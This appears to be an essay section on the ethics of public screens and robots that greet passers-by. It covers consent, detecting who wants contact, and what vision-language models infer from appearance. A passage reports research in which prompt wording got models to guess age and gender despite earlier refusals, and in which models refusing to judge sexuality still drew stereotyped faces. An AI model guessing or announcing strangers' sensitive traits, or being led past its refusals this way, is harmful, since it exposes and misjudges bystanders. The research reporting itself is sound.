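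The number of greetings also matters. The man at the street corner has no reason to think the woman he taps will object. An operator whose screen greets 2,000 people a day can be sure some of them would have said no, though he can't tell which. He can defend the greeting only by arguing that it imposes very little on those people.

That argument is harder to make for the remark about her coat. Strangers do sometimes compliment each other's clothes, and a quiet compliment might pass the same test as the greeting. But the installation announces its remark to the whole hall, and many people who like compliments would refuse one made so publicly.

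The guess about her mood fails both parts of the test. The screen doesn't need to announce it, and a woman having a bad morning could easily have reasons for not wanting dozens of strangers to hear about it.

Recording is different because there is time to ask. Simons quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who allowed presumed consent only if there is overwhelming evidence that the person would agree, there is no chance to ask, and the act prevents serious harm instead of merely benefiting her. Pushing someone out of the path of a truck meets all three conditions. Almost nothing the installation does would meet them, including the greeting, so someone who accepts Feinberg's limits should probably side with the waiting view. Even people who find these limits too strict can accept his point that presumed consent isn't enough when asking is easy. Once the remark is over, the operator can ask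 the commuter for permission to keep the video.

If she let the operator keep the recording, she would not have agreed to its publication. European data protection authorities treat uploading a recording as a separate use that needs its own legal basis. They doubt that an operator could find a legal basis for posting footage from a car park barrier to amuse people.

Suppose instead that the commuter smiles and says "good morning" back. She has agreed to a brief exchange, but not to a discussion of her face. Sarathy and colleagues describe a guest at an expensive restaurant who holds out his arms when the head waiter asks, "May I?" The waiter may take his coat but not pat him down, although an airport guard could. The setting determines what the guest has agreed to, and in a station a returned greeting can't mean much more than that she is willing to hear another friendly sentence.

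An act that needs no consent can also start to need it partway through. In another of their examples, a student at a shared library table can spread out his books freely until they cross the middle. Similarly, the screen can show its pictures to the whole hall without anyone's consent, but it needs consent once it directs them at one person.

### What stopping to look means

Stopping in front of the screen isn't a recognised way for the commuter to consent, though the operator will be tempted to treat it as one. The magician's volunteer did agree without words, because stepping into the box is a recognised way of agreeing to be shut in. Simons quotes a similar distinction from the legal scholar Scott Hershovitz, between holding out an arm to a nurse giving vaccinations, which is a common signal, and standing on a street corner, which doesn't signal anything.

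People stop in stations to check their phones, wait for friends or find out what a strange machine is. They may be interested in the machine without wanting to interact with it, like the people who looked at Yu and colleagues' campus robot and then walked on.

Stopping is better evidence of consent if the machine has first made clear what will happen next, as the Berlin screens did by inviting people to step close and play. Even there, the screen went beyond what two girls had agreed to, and they walked away when they saw themselves.

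### A robot in a church

Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, describe a robot that spoke first to people who came close. They placed the robot, a Furhat tabletop head with a face projected from inside, in a large working church in the United Kingdom that is also a visitor attraction. For three days it answered questions about the church's history and asked visitors to complete an exit survey, in six languages. One researcher walked around the church and took notes.

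The team didn't film, because it thought that getting informed consent would make the encounters unnatural. It also thought a written consent form would be impractical, so it put an A2 sign next to the robot. The sign explained the research, listed the data the team collected and said that the equipment processed everything on site.

The sign changed the encounters anyway. Visitors walked up to the sign first instead of the robot, and some left after reading it without speaking to the robot. People reading it stood in front of the robot, and others who might have talked to the robot saw them and decided not to wait. Blair and colleagues think their wording was too complex and technical. They also say that the sign would not exist outside a research project, but an operator in the EU who used a camera would have to put up some kind of notice.

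Another group of visitors came up to the robot and looked at it. The robot took this as a sign that they wanted to talk, and spoke. They didn't answer, but kept looking at it and eventually walked off. Blair and colleagues treat this mainly as a difficulty for the robot, which ends up "talking into the void", but the visitors may have been content just to look at it, as they would at other things in the building. The robot had good reason to speak at first, since people who approach and look at someone often want to talk, but once the visitors didn't answer, it no longer had good reason to think they did.

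Distance was an equally poor guide. A couple who had no interest in the robot stood very close to it, leaning against its microphone stand while they photographed the church.

Two other visitors explained why they would rather not be addressed. One happily used ChatGPT at home and at work but didn't want other people to see them using AI in public. The other was afraid that the robot would start talking, disturb the quiet and make people look at them. An operator who assumed that visitors would accept a greeting would have been wrong about both. The study gives no counts for any of these groups, so it can't show how common they are.

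### Asking changes the encounter

*NarraGuide* (2025) reports the same problem with a robot that let people tour a museum remotely. The robot carried a sign saying that it was recording for a research study, and most bystanders who noticed the robot walked away without engaging with it. The team attributes this to the sign. But neither this team nor Blair's tested its robot without a sign, and people also ignore robots that carry none, as thousands did on the campus path. The signs probably put some people off, but it is unclear how many.

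*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), about barrel robots in New York plazas, reports that its researchers avoided flyers and posters because these might have kept some people away and attracted others who came only to see the robots. The researchers therefore asked for consent only after people had interacted with a robot.

Bu and colleagues did the same in their Astor Place study. Their ethics board waived parts of the usual consent procedure because the risk was minimal and the research would have been impracticable otherwise. The team recorded spoken consent instead of signatures, because a signed form would have been the only record linking a person to the study. It didn't seek consent from passers-by who were only incidentally involved, because it considered their encounters trivial.

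Consent given afterwards can cover the use of a recording, but it comes too late to cover the approach. The researchers had an ethics board to judge whether the approach was harmless, but an operator who installs a talking screen may have to judge this alone.

A notice that puts people off may still have worked. Some of the visitors who read the church's sign and left may have understood it and decided against taking part, which is what informed consent is supposed to allow. The people who gave up because someone was blocking the robot made no such decision, nor did anyone confused by the wording. A shorter sign further from the robot would have helped both groups. People who come for the experience may be much harder to put off, as the makers of the AI & Me booth found when they threw away their consent forms after an hour.

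### Notices, zones and ways out

If asking each person beforehand is impractical, the operator can try several substitutes.

A notice at the entrance lets people know about the machine before they meet it. The EDPB recommends an eye-level sign, placed before the monitored area, that states the purpose, who is responsible, what rights people have and where to find the details. The commuter then knows whom to complain to and can take another route if there is one. The sign won't inform people who can't see it or don't know the language, and probably won't inform most people running for a train. Others could read it but don't bother, and they were the majority at Nedovescu and Mot's booth.

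The operator could also mark a zone on the floor and have the screen speak only to people inside it. Stepping over the line is then a recognisable signal, as long as the marking is labelled to explain this. But in a rush-hour crowd, some people will cross the line because others push them or because the zone lies on the shortest way to the platform. Newcomers may not notice the marking beneath the crowd. Children may step in eagerly, but they can't give valid consent.

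A wordless signal comes closer to how strangers approach each other. The screen might brighten slightly as the commuter comes near and speak only if she stops and turns to face it. If she isn't interested, she can keep walking without refusing anything, and nobody around her will know the screen made an offer. Blind travellers and people looking at their phones would miss the signal. The screen would also mistake the church visitors who only wanted to look for people who wanted to talk, so it should say one short thing and then wait. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish refusing consent from withholding it for now, as when a diner covers a glass and says "not yet". Silence after a greeting could mean either, and in both cases the screen should stop.

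An easy exit limits how long an unwanted call lasts. In tort law a person can withdraw consent at any time, and a machine can respect that by going quiet as soon as the passer-by turns away or says no. Sarathy and colleagues argue that designers need to make even a robot's automatic behaviour, such as gaze and gestures, respond to changes in consent. A robot that stops talking but keeps staring at her is still singling her out. Leaving is still difficult for people stuck in a queue or a dense crowd, and it doesn't help someone who was already embarrassed by the machine's first sentence.

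Deletion on request gives the commuter some control over the recording, and European data protection authorities accept irreversible blurring as deletion. But she has to know that she was recorded and help the operator find the footage. At a shopping mall with 30,000 visitors a day, the authorities would expect someone who wants a copy of her footage to say when she passed, to within about an hour. If she asks after the operator has deleted it, he can only tell her so. An operator who has put a video online must take reasonable steps to tell others using it that she wants it erased, but he can't delete the copies on strangers' phones.

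### A notice that nobody can avoid

Critics of notices object that people can't choose to accept something they can't avoid. Suppose a sign at the only entrance reads, "By entering this hall you agree to be filmed and spoken to." A commuter says aloud that she doesn't agree, then walks in because her train leaves in four minutes. If the operator still claims she consented, he is relying on constructive consent, which Simons wants to abolish.

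EU data protection law largely favours the passer-by. Walking into an area marked as monitored is not in itself consent to the cameras there. According to the European Data Protection Board, consent can justify video surveillance only in exceptional cases, because everyone in view has to give it. Its example is a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when important guests arrive. Those guests have agreed, but the cameras also scan everyone else in the lobby, so the hotel needs their consent too.

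The operator can reply that he doesn't need consent for everything. Hershovitz says that the man who taps the woman on the shoulder at the street corner doesn't have her permission, but doesn't need it. The American Law Institute says that people should not be liable for some minor and clearly socially justifiable contacts, even though nobody has genuinely consented to them. Nobody agrees to hear departure announcements either. On this account, the sign is there to inform people, which it can do whether or not they have a choice.

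This is a good reply for departure announcements and perhaps for a quiet greeting. But the operator can no longer say that the commuter agreed, so he has to show that what the screen does to her is minor and justified. The sign doesn't help him show that, because warning her about a loud remark on her mood doesn't make the remark more justified.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that consent a person would have given if asked is "no consent at all". Simons disagrees and thinks such consent has a useful though secondary place in tort law. If Dworkin is right, an operator who presumes that people will accept a greeting is presenting his own judgement about how to treat them as theirs.

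A station operator could give passers-by a real choice by keeping the installation out of one entrance or putting it in a side hall. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a taxi driver would similarly be in a better position if he had offered his passenger another route and she had still, reluctantly, taken the first. The alternative has to be about as convenient, though, because a ten-minute detour is no use to a woman whose train leaves in four minutes.

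## Whether a machine can tell who wants to be approached

A camera records only what people do, so a machine has to infer whether someone wants to talk. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) defines engagement as willingness to attend to and interact with a robot, and estimates it from the directions of a person's head and torso and their distance from the robot. Someone looking for the platform number above a screen in a station hall could produce the same measurements as someone hoping for a chat. If the screen could tell them apart, it could greet only the people who wanted to talk, its operator would not have to guess about a whole crowd, and the case for making machines wait to be addressed would be much weaker.

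### A robot that learned when to keep quiet

*Can User-Centered Reinforcement Learning Allow a Robot to Attract Passersby* (Ozaki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes a palm-sized robot that tried to get people in the entrance of a company building to start a film on a tablet. Visitors sat nearby waiting for employees. Some got bored and wandered over to the exhibits, while others crossed the same space to get to the toilet. The team wanted the robot to call out to the bored visitors and leave the others alone.

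A depth camera tracked each person's position and head angle. Software used these to assign the person one of seven states: not found, passing by, looking, hesitating, approaching, engaged with the robot, or leaving. The robot responded to the person's two most recent states, such as passing by and then looking, which made 49 possible situations. It could take ten actions: wait five seconds, greet the person, look at them, make a joyful movement, blink, say "I'm sorry", "Excuse me" or "It's rainy today", explain how to start the film, or say goodbye.

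It chose among them by *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error. The robot keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation, which estimates how well that action turns out. After acting, it calculates a reward, which goes up if the person has moved closer to using the service and down if their new state suggests more discomfort. A further term applies whenever the robot does anything but wait. It then updates the table:

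new value = 0.5 × old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.999 × best value available in the new situation)

The last term rewards actions that have no immediate benefit but lead to a good outcome, such as looking back at a person who then comes over.

After three days of learning, the values looked sensible. For someone who kept walking past, waiting had a value of 1.1 and the other nine actions all had negative values. For someone who kept looking at the robot, the best action was to look back.

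The team then switched off the learning and compared the trained robot with the untrained one, which used a rough table the researchers had filled in by hand. Each episode ran from a person's arrival to their departure. A call counted as wanted if the person used the service and unwanted otherwise. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Before learning | After learning |
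|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 87 | 122 |
| Wanted calls | 11 | 7 |
| Unwanted calls | 59 | 23 |
| Silent, and the person did not use the service | 17 | 92 |
| Silent, but the person used the service | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Episodes with an unwanted call | 68% | 19% |
| Calls that were unwanted | 84% | 77% |

Ozaki and colleagues concluded from the rise in accuracy that the robot could attract passers-by without causing discomfort. The trained robot did bother fewer people, but 23 of its 30 calls were still unwanted. If it had chosen its targets no better than the untrained robot did, about 25 would have been unwanted, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from calling out less often, in 25 per cent of episodes instead of 80 per cent.

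It also attracted fewer people. Someone used the service in 6 per cent of episodes, down from 13 per cent. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this drop, because a robot can score well by staying silent when most people aren't interested. A robot that never spoke would have scored 0.94 on the second set of episodes, even if all seven people who used the service counted as missed.

Nobody asked the passers-by how they felt. If someone enjoyed the greeting but had no time for a film, it counted as an unwanted call, and if someone watched the film only out of politeness, it counted as a success. If the robot stayed silent and someone who would have liked a greeting walked on, the silence counted as correct, so the robot may have missed people despite the zeros in the table. The team took its rule about discomfort from its own earlier study, but the paper states the rule backwards, with the harm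 falling on people who use the service.

### Why an accurate detector still picks the wrong people

Suppose 1,000 commuters cross the station hall and 30 of them would enjoy talking to the screen. The screen has a good detector, which picks out 90 per cent of the willing people and wrongly picks out only 10 per cent of the others. It therefore greets 27 willing commuters and 97 unwilling ones, so 78 per cent of its greetings are unwanted. The detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 commuters correctly, which is 70 fewer than if it had classified everyone as unwilling and the screen had never spoken.

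This is the *base-rate problem*: when few people want contact, even a small error rate among the many who don't produces more mistakes than successes. If *p* is the share of people who are willing, *h* the share of willing people the detector picks out, and *f* the share of unwilling people it picks out by mistake, then:

share of greetings that are welcome = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the greetings to be welcome in this example, *f* would have to fall from 10 per cent to below 3 per cent without the detector missing any more willing people.

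Thirty in a thousand is a realistic figure for how many passers-by want to be approached. In *HUI360*, Lorenzo-Louis, Amadio and colleagues (2026) recorded a stationary robot that offered people food, stickers and pins at nine sites over three months. They followed people through the video and counted an interaction when someone reached the robot's plate, which happened in 375 of 4,310 tracks, or 9 per cent. They also labelled video of the rubbish barrels in Astor Place and a second New York square, where people used a barrel in fewer than 2 per cent of tracks. The software sometimes lost someone and started a new track, so one person could account for several. More people may also have been willing to chat than to throw something away.

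The base rate also depends on whom the machine considers. If the screen considered only people who had already stopped and turned towards it, perhaps 400 in 1,000 would want to talk. The same detector would then greet 360 willing people and 60 unwilling ones, so 86 per cent of its greetings would be welcome. Detection therefore works best on people who have already shown some interest, which is close to what people who want machines to wait recommend.

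### Predicting who will come over

Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues also trained models to predict, one second ahead, who would use the robot. The models used each person's size and position in the picture and 17 points on the body. Given one person who went on to use the robot and one who didn't, the best model gave the user a higher score 91 per cent of the time at sites it had not been trained on. For the New York barrels, the figure was 88 per cent.

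Predicting which of two people will make contact is easier than picking that person out of a crowd. On *average precision*, a measure that drops when false alarms outnumber correct ones, the same models scored 0.60 and 0.24 out of a possible 1. In a separate comparison, the best model ranked 97 per cent of pairs correctly a third of a second before contact, but only 77 per cent two seconds before. Someone walking at a normal pace covers nearly three metres in two seconds. By the time the prediction is reliable, the person has almost arrived and hardly needs an invitation.

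Operators will usually install a machine somewhere other than where its developers trained it. In *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from either the stationary robot or the New York barrels and tested them on the other. Each model gives a person a score, and the robot acts if the score is above a threshold. With thresholds set on data from the robot used in training, the neural networks that used people's size and position identified at most 17 per cent of the people who went on to touch the other robot.

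In New York, a rule based only on how large a person looked in the picture did better than the trained models. It correctly flagged 61 per cent of the people who touched a barrel and wrongly flagged 13.3 per cent of the others. But only 3 per cent of the people in that test touched a barrel, so by the formula above, about one alert in eight was correct.

Some cues predicted opposite behavior with the two robots. People who faced the camera were more likely to touch either robot, but the head tilt that predicted contact with one predicted no contact with the other. Yang and colleagues suspect the cameras' heights were responsible. They say an operator has to adjust the threshold at each new site. To do that properly, the operator would need to find out who there wants contact, which might mean bothering some people who don't.

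Both teams predict physical contact, which is easier to label than willingness to be approached but isn't the same thing. A person may take a sticker while hoping the robot keeps quiet, or never touch the robot despite being someone who would love a conversation.

### What vision-language models add

A vision-language model might do better because it has general knowledge of how people behave. Bu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 108 clips from their café trial, which the software had selected because someone seemed to turn their head. The model described the person's behaviour correctly in 60 per cent of the clips but chose a suitable action in 73 or 74 per cent, depending on how the team combined its answers. An expert who had helped label the recordings judged the results, and the team did not compare the model's choices with those of a simpler rule.

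The model was less reliable in uncertain cases. The software collected five analyses of each clip and gathered more evidence if they conflicted too much. The expert agreed with that choice in only 5 of 11 cases under one method and 10 of 22 under the other. The first method's final descriptions also included five invented behaviours.

Bu and colleagues argue that people allow for such mistakes by repeating a signal that a robot has missed. If a man looks away and the robot keeps coming, he will probably look away again more obviously. The second signal helps the robot correct its mistake, but the man has had to refuse twice.

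The operator's instructions can also affect how a model interprets a scene. In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o sometimes judged that people in pictures needed help when they did not, because its instructions said the robot's job was to assist. When the researchers told it to give flyers only to people willing to accept them, it chose to approach 18 of 25 people photographed while busy with activities such as cooking, reading or fishing. Little in such pictures suggests that anyone wants a flyer, although the researchers treated these cases as having no right answer.

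A version given written descriptions of the scene and where the person was facing approached only 7 of the 25. Both versions waited in all three of the clearer cases, such as a woman on the phone. An advertiser who tells a model to find interested customers should therefore expect it to overestimate how many people are interested.

Smaller models have done worse. Galatolo, Cumbal and colleagues (*Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots*, 2026) filmed ten people trying to get help from a robot that was already talking to someone else. They gave models a single frame and four descriptions to choose from, such as that the person was waiting for a turn or in a rush to talk. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, scored 21 per cent, and Qwen 2.5, with seven billion, scored 34 per cent. Adding a module that made the models process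 the image a second time raised these scores to 32 and 37 per cent. A single frame leaves out movement, which people rely on heavily, but models can also do poorly with video. In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters classified engagement in videos correctly 35 per cent of the time, and a version with 26 billion did so 30 per cent of the time.

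Much stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores are probably a lower bound. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the base rate would still be low, and developers would still need to find out from passers-by whether the model's guesses were right.

### People who do not fit the pattern

Outward signs of interest differ between groups. *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J* (2024) compares conversations in several languages, using observers' ratings of how engaged the speakers were. Lively body movement was correlated with higher engagement among the French, German and English speakers but hardly at all among the Japanese speakers, for whom smiling was a better sign of engagement. Energetic hand movements were correlated with slightly higher engagement among the French speakers and slightly lower engagement among the German speakers.

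A model trained on the European conversations had an average squared error of 0.013 on other European ones and 0.033 on Japanese ones. For a model trained on Japanese conversations, the error was 0.017 on other Japanese ones and 0.047 on European ones. Briefly retraining each model on the other group reduced its error on that group to about 0.015. This is encouraging for an operator who knows which groups will come past, but people from all over the world use a large railway station.

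Culture doesn't explain every gap in how accurately machines estimate engagement. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition to match human ratings of engagement. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the best scores were 0.82 for conversations in English, French and German and 0.66 for Japanese and Chinese, although the organisers' training data included all five languages. The best score was 0.80 for Indonesian, Spanish, Italian and Arabic, which that data did not include.

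Children were harder to read. The best score for social engagement, on a comparable scale, was 0.65 when children played with each other and 0.46 when they played with a robot. Most children played silently with the robot, so the software had less information to use.

A machine can also misjudge where someone is looking. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed someone at a table looking at one of several objects, sometimes with the head turned towards another. Vision-language models did much worse than people at naming the object, mainly because they relied on the direction of the head instead of the eyes. A commuter who faces the platform while watching the screen from the corner of her eye would probably seem uninterested. For a man with partial sight who turns his head to use the part of his vision that works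 best, the more likely mistake is that he would seem interested when he isn't.

Unusual movement could also mislead these systems. A man with a walking stick who slows down near the robot in the office entrance might count as hesitating. Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues discarded detections with too few visible points on the body. This is a sensible way to remove errors, but it could also exclude someone whose wheelchair hides their legs. The researchers give no separate results for disabled people, so a good overall score could hide poor performance for this group.

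### How sure a machine should be

No detector will be perfect, so an operator has to decide how likely a person must be to welcome a call before the machine makes it. Bu and colleagues give a rule for this in an appendix, though their own system doesn't use it. The robot should approach if the probability that the person wants contact is higher than:

harm of an unwanted call / (benefit of a wanted call + harm of missing someone + harm of an unwanted call)

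If a wanted greeting does as much good as an unwanted one does harm, and missing someone does no harm, a machine should approach people who are more than 50 per cent likely to want it. If the screen could save someone from missing the last train, and this is worth 50 times the harm of an interruption, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent. The trained robot in the office entrance made 7 wanted calls and 23 unwanted ones, so each wanted call would have to do more than three times as much good as an unwanted one did harm, which is hard to believe of a promotional film.

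People who want machines to wait for others to approach them should change their minds about spoken greetings if a trial in an ordinary station showed that most of the people a machine greeted were glad of it. The researchers would have to ask both the people the machine greeted and those it left alone. The result would need to hold at several sites and for people who move or look around in unusual ways. Some would still object to a camera that studies everyone to find the few who want to be approached.

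None of these studies compared the machine with a tactful person choosing whom to greet in the same place. That comparison would be the most useful result for those who would let a machine behave like a considerate stranger. If the person chose much better, the machine would not yet meet that standard. If the person did just as badly, supporters would have to justify an approach more by the value of what the stranger has to say, such as telling someone they dropped a glove, and less by skill at reading faces.

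Whether a machine can tell who wants to be approached matters less to defenders of anonymous tailoring, since a screen that silently changes an advertisement doesn't need to know who wants to talk. Defenders of art and comedy expect the target to be glad afterwards even if she would have refused beforehand, so the machine would have to predict that instead. A study could test their expectation by asking people a day later. If most of those who had laughed at the time were still glad, an operator could at least use laughter to decide which jokes to keep. He could not if many felt like the woman in Mannheim, who laughed at the booth's verdict and then felt sick.

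## What can be inferred from a stranger's appearance

A machine that approaches only willing people still has to decide what to say to them, and tailored remarks usually start from how a person looks. How much harm such a remark can do depends on what the machine has to assume about the person to make it.

### Visible, guessed and sensitive remarks

A *visible* remark mentions something anyone nearby can see, such as a red coat or a cello case. A *guessed* remark depends on a conclusion the speaker could easily get wrong, such as the person's age, gender or mood. A *sensitive* remark concerns something people often keep from strangers, or that strangers may hold against them, such as ethnicity, health, pregnancy, religion, sexuality or poverty.

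A remark's grade depends on what it implies, not on how easily a camera picks up the detail. A headscarf and worn-out shoes are as easy to see as a coat, but a joke about the headscarf is also about religion, and one about the shoes is also about money. Weight is easy to see too, yet some visitors to the AI & Me booth were so upset by what it said about theirs that they took off their jackets and tried again. Remarks about visible details are therefore safest when they cover only things people have chosen to wear or carry.

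Guessed and sensitive remarks can harm someone by being wrong in public, or by being right in public and telling strangers something she had kept from them. Suppose *a* is the chance that the guess is right, *R* the harm of being right in public and *W* the harm of being wrong:

expected harm = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *W*

When a machine guesses a stranger's age, a wrong guess usually does more harm than a right one, so a more accurate machine does less harm. But when it guesses the sexual orientation of a man who hasn't told his colleagues that he is gay, a right guess may harm him far more than a wrong one. In that case, every improvement in accuracy makes the machine more dangerous to him.

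### How much models can work out

In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models could infer personal traits from photographs. They collected ten photographs from each of 251 volunteers, along with the true answers for 12 traits, including health, income and personality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 79.7 out of 100 with a carefully written prompt. A system in which one model studied the photographs and another asked it follow-up questions scored 90.5. Human judges, who could use search engines, scored 75.5 on a sample of the same people.

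A screen in a station hall would have much less information than the systems tested. The volunteers had picked photographs that contained clues to the answers, and the scoring gave partial credit for near misses. Claude's score fell to 62.2 when it had five photographs instead of ten. The best system also took over three minutes per person, and a commuter would have boarded her train by then.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, had models guess seven traits of the people who made 508 everyday videos. Many of the best scores came from models that rarely answered, although the researchers call the models' ability superhuman. GPT-4o-mini was right about people's occupations 77 per cent of the time, but gave an answer for only 3.5 per cent of the videos. Qwen-VL-Max answered more often. It did better than the human judges on gender, marital status, location and occupation,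 but worse on age, education and income. For income, it chose the right one of six bands 18 per cent of the time, barely above the 17 per cent expected from random guessing.

Some of the reasoning was also poor. One model inferred that a person was single because no partner or relative appeared in the video. A screen that used the same reasoning would label most commuters single, because most of them travel alone.

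Age and gender are easier to guess because a face carries more information about them. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models on recordings of people from several countries.

| What the model had to guess | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from an image | 97.5% | 48.8–95.0% |
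| Age to within five years, from an image | 63.1% | 42.8–52.5% |
| Skin tone to within one step on a six-step scale | 87.8% | 43.4–50.0% |
| Country, from a face | 83.2% | 17.5–38.9% |
| Language, from speech | 99.7% | 49.4–95.1% |

Sajib, Morol and colleagues (2026) found in *VLAgeBench* that GPT-4o's age guesses on another collection of faces were off by 4.9 years on average. About a third were off by more than five years. Newer models probably do better, but a machine that announces ages to a crowd would still embarrass many people.

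### Who gets the wrong answer

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* audit found that commercial software for classifying gender was nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about more than 30 per cent of darker-skinned women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the companies updated their systems after the audit and substantially reduced the gap.

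Most of the models Elobaid tested classified men and women about equally well from images, but Elobaid doesn't break down the gender errors by skin tone, so these results can't show whether darker-skinned women are still misclassified disproportionately often.

The models misjudged age more often for older people than for younger people. In one set of images, the three smaller models came within five years of the right age for 8 to 32 per cent of people over 70, and Gemini did so for 40 per cent. For people under 30, the four models did so for 55 to 74 per cent. The models' most common guesses for people over 70 were between 60 and 67.

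Specialised age-estimation software is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes tests by NIST, the American standards agency, in which the newest programs had lower average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups. Some gaps remain, even in the leading programs. One had a false negative rate of 6.0 per cent for women and 12.8 per cent for men, although these were among the lowest rates NIST had recorded.

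The models' errors were most lopsided for skin tone. One of the smaller models assigned 96 per cent of the people in one set of images to the same middle tone. For people with the darkest skin, each of the three smaller models was right at most 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for Gemini. *TrueSkin* (2025) found that four other models named skin tone correctly 40 to 49 per cent of the time and leaned towards lighter tones.

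A stranger's skin tone may affect what a model writes in a greeting, even if the greeting doesn't mention it. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked models whether people in pictures had various personality traits. For more than 80 per cent of the negative traits, the models were more likely to answer yes about people with the darkest skin than about people in general. A model told to tease passers-by could therefore be harsher to some of them, and an operator who checked its remarks one at a time would probably not notice.

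### Whether models refuse to guess

Developers train many models to decline questions about people's private traits. *MMDT* (2025) reports that Claude and Gemini models refused every question about a person's age or ethnicity.

Later tests got answers from models in the same families. Elobaid required replies in a fixed format, with a list of options for traits such as gender and country, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question about an image. Sajib and colleagues told the models to give their best guess if they couldn't estimate someone's age, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied. Both the model versions and the wording differed from the earlier tests, so it is unclear which change led the models to answer. Either way, an operator can't assume that a model that refused last year will refuse now.

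Open models, which anyone can download and run, often refuse much less. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) asked three of them direct questions about the age, gender, race, eye colour or weight of people in 400 images. The models refused 2.8, 9.0 and 53.7 per cent of the time. Models also include such details when asked only to describe a picture, and refusal training doesn't help much there because nobody has asked about those details. In a talking installation, the description may go straight into the prompt that produces the greeting.

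A model can also refuse to state a conclusion but still act on the stereotype behind it. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked Gemini and GPT models whether people in 150 AI-generated portraits were gay or straight, and both consistently declined. But when the researchers asked them to redraw faces to look gay or straight, Gemini almost always complied and GPT usually did. Image classifiers trained on the results could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

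This shows that the models have a stock picture of what a gay person looks like and will draw it, not that they can recognise who is gay. The models also wrote systematically different character sketches for different versions of the same face. An installation that invents stories about passers-by could do the same, even if its model would never answer a direct question about anyone's sexuality.

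### Moods and facial movements

The station installation tells the commuter that her day seems to have started badly. To conclude this from her face, the software has to detect that she is frowning, then infer that she is frowning because she is unhappy. It can detect a frown fairly well, but inferring the cause is much harder. She may be reading a distant departure board or have the sun in her eyes.

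Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces and emotions in 2019 and concluded that software might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019). Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study of actors portraying emotions. The actors used a variety of facial movements for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably go with the same emotion, which suggests that a scowl alone isn't reliable evidence of anger.

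Newer vision-language models can use posture and surroundings as well as the face, which should help. A woman running with a suitcase is probably worried about missing her train. But in the café clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash often misdescribed even what people were doing, which is easier to see than a feeling. A station hall also offers few clues about what happened to someone before she arrived.

An operator could make the screen more accurate by having it mention only the frown, but "You're frowning" is still a comment on her body, and most people would hear it as a comment on her mood.

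### Gender and misgendering

Gemini identified gender correctly 97.5 per cent of the time in Elobaid's test. At that rate, a system that greeted 2,000 people a day as "sir" or "madam" would get about 50 of them wrong. The test used only two gender categories, so the figure leaves out people who are neither men nor women, and a system limited to those categories can't classify them correctly.

Os Keyes made a broader version of this objection in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018). Keyes argued that research on automatic gender recognition mostly treated gender as one of two values that a machine could read from a body, and so had no place for trans people. Improving accuracy on the same two categories does not address that objection.

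For many people, being addressed as the wrong gender is a brief annoyance. Calling a trans woman "sir" over a loudspeaker may harm her in two ways, because it misgenders her and may lead the people beside her to conclude that she is trans. To correct the machine, she would have to discuss her gender with it in front of a crowd.

An operator can usually avoid guessing a stranger's gender with little effort. Herruzo (2022), in *Interactive Media in Public Spaces*, describes an installation at the J. Paul Getty Museum that guessed visitors' age, gender and facial expression, then displayed a title and description in the style of the museum's catalogue. One text, about a frightened young woman, began, "To her horror, she thought only of demons." During testing, students on the project worried that the gender guesses would make visitors uncomfortable, so the team stopped using the guesses and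 rewrote the texts with "they" and "the person".

The installation worked without guessing anyone's gender, and nearly any greeting in English would too. In languages whose adjectives mark gender, the writer has to choose phrases more carefully, but "good morning" rarely causes trouble.

### Three greetings for the commuter

Suppose the station screen has three possible greetings for the woman in the red coat, and a colleague is walking a few steps behind her.

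| Greeting | What it assumes | If it is wrong | If it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning. That is a very red coat." | Nothing beyond what people can see | She is briefly puzzled | Everyone looks at the coat |
| "Good morning, young lady. Cheer up!" | Her age, gender and mood | She has to correct the screen or put up with it | Her colleague learns that she is unhappy |
| "Good morning. Take the lift, now that there are two of you." | That she is pregnant | The hall hears that she looks pregnant | Her colleague hears before she has told anyone at work |

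The remark about the coat reveals the least about her but singles her out most precisely. If hers is the only red coat in the hall, everyone can tell the remark is about her, whereas "young lady" could refer to any of several people. It also interrupts her just as much as a remark on a more sensitive subject would.

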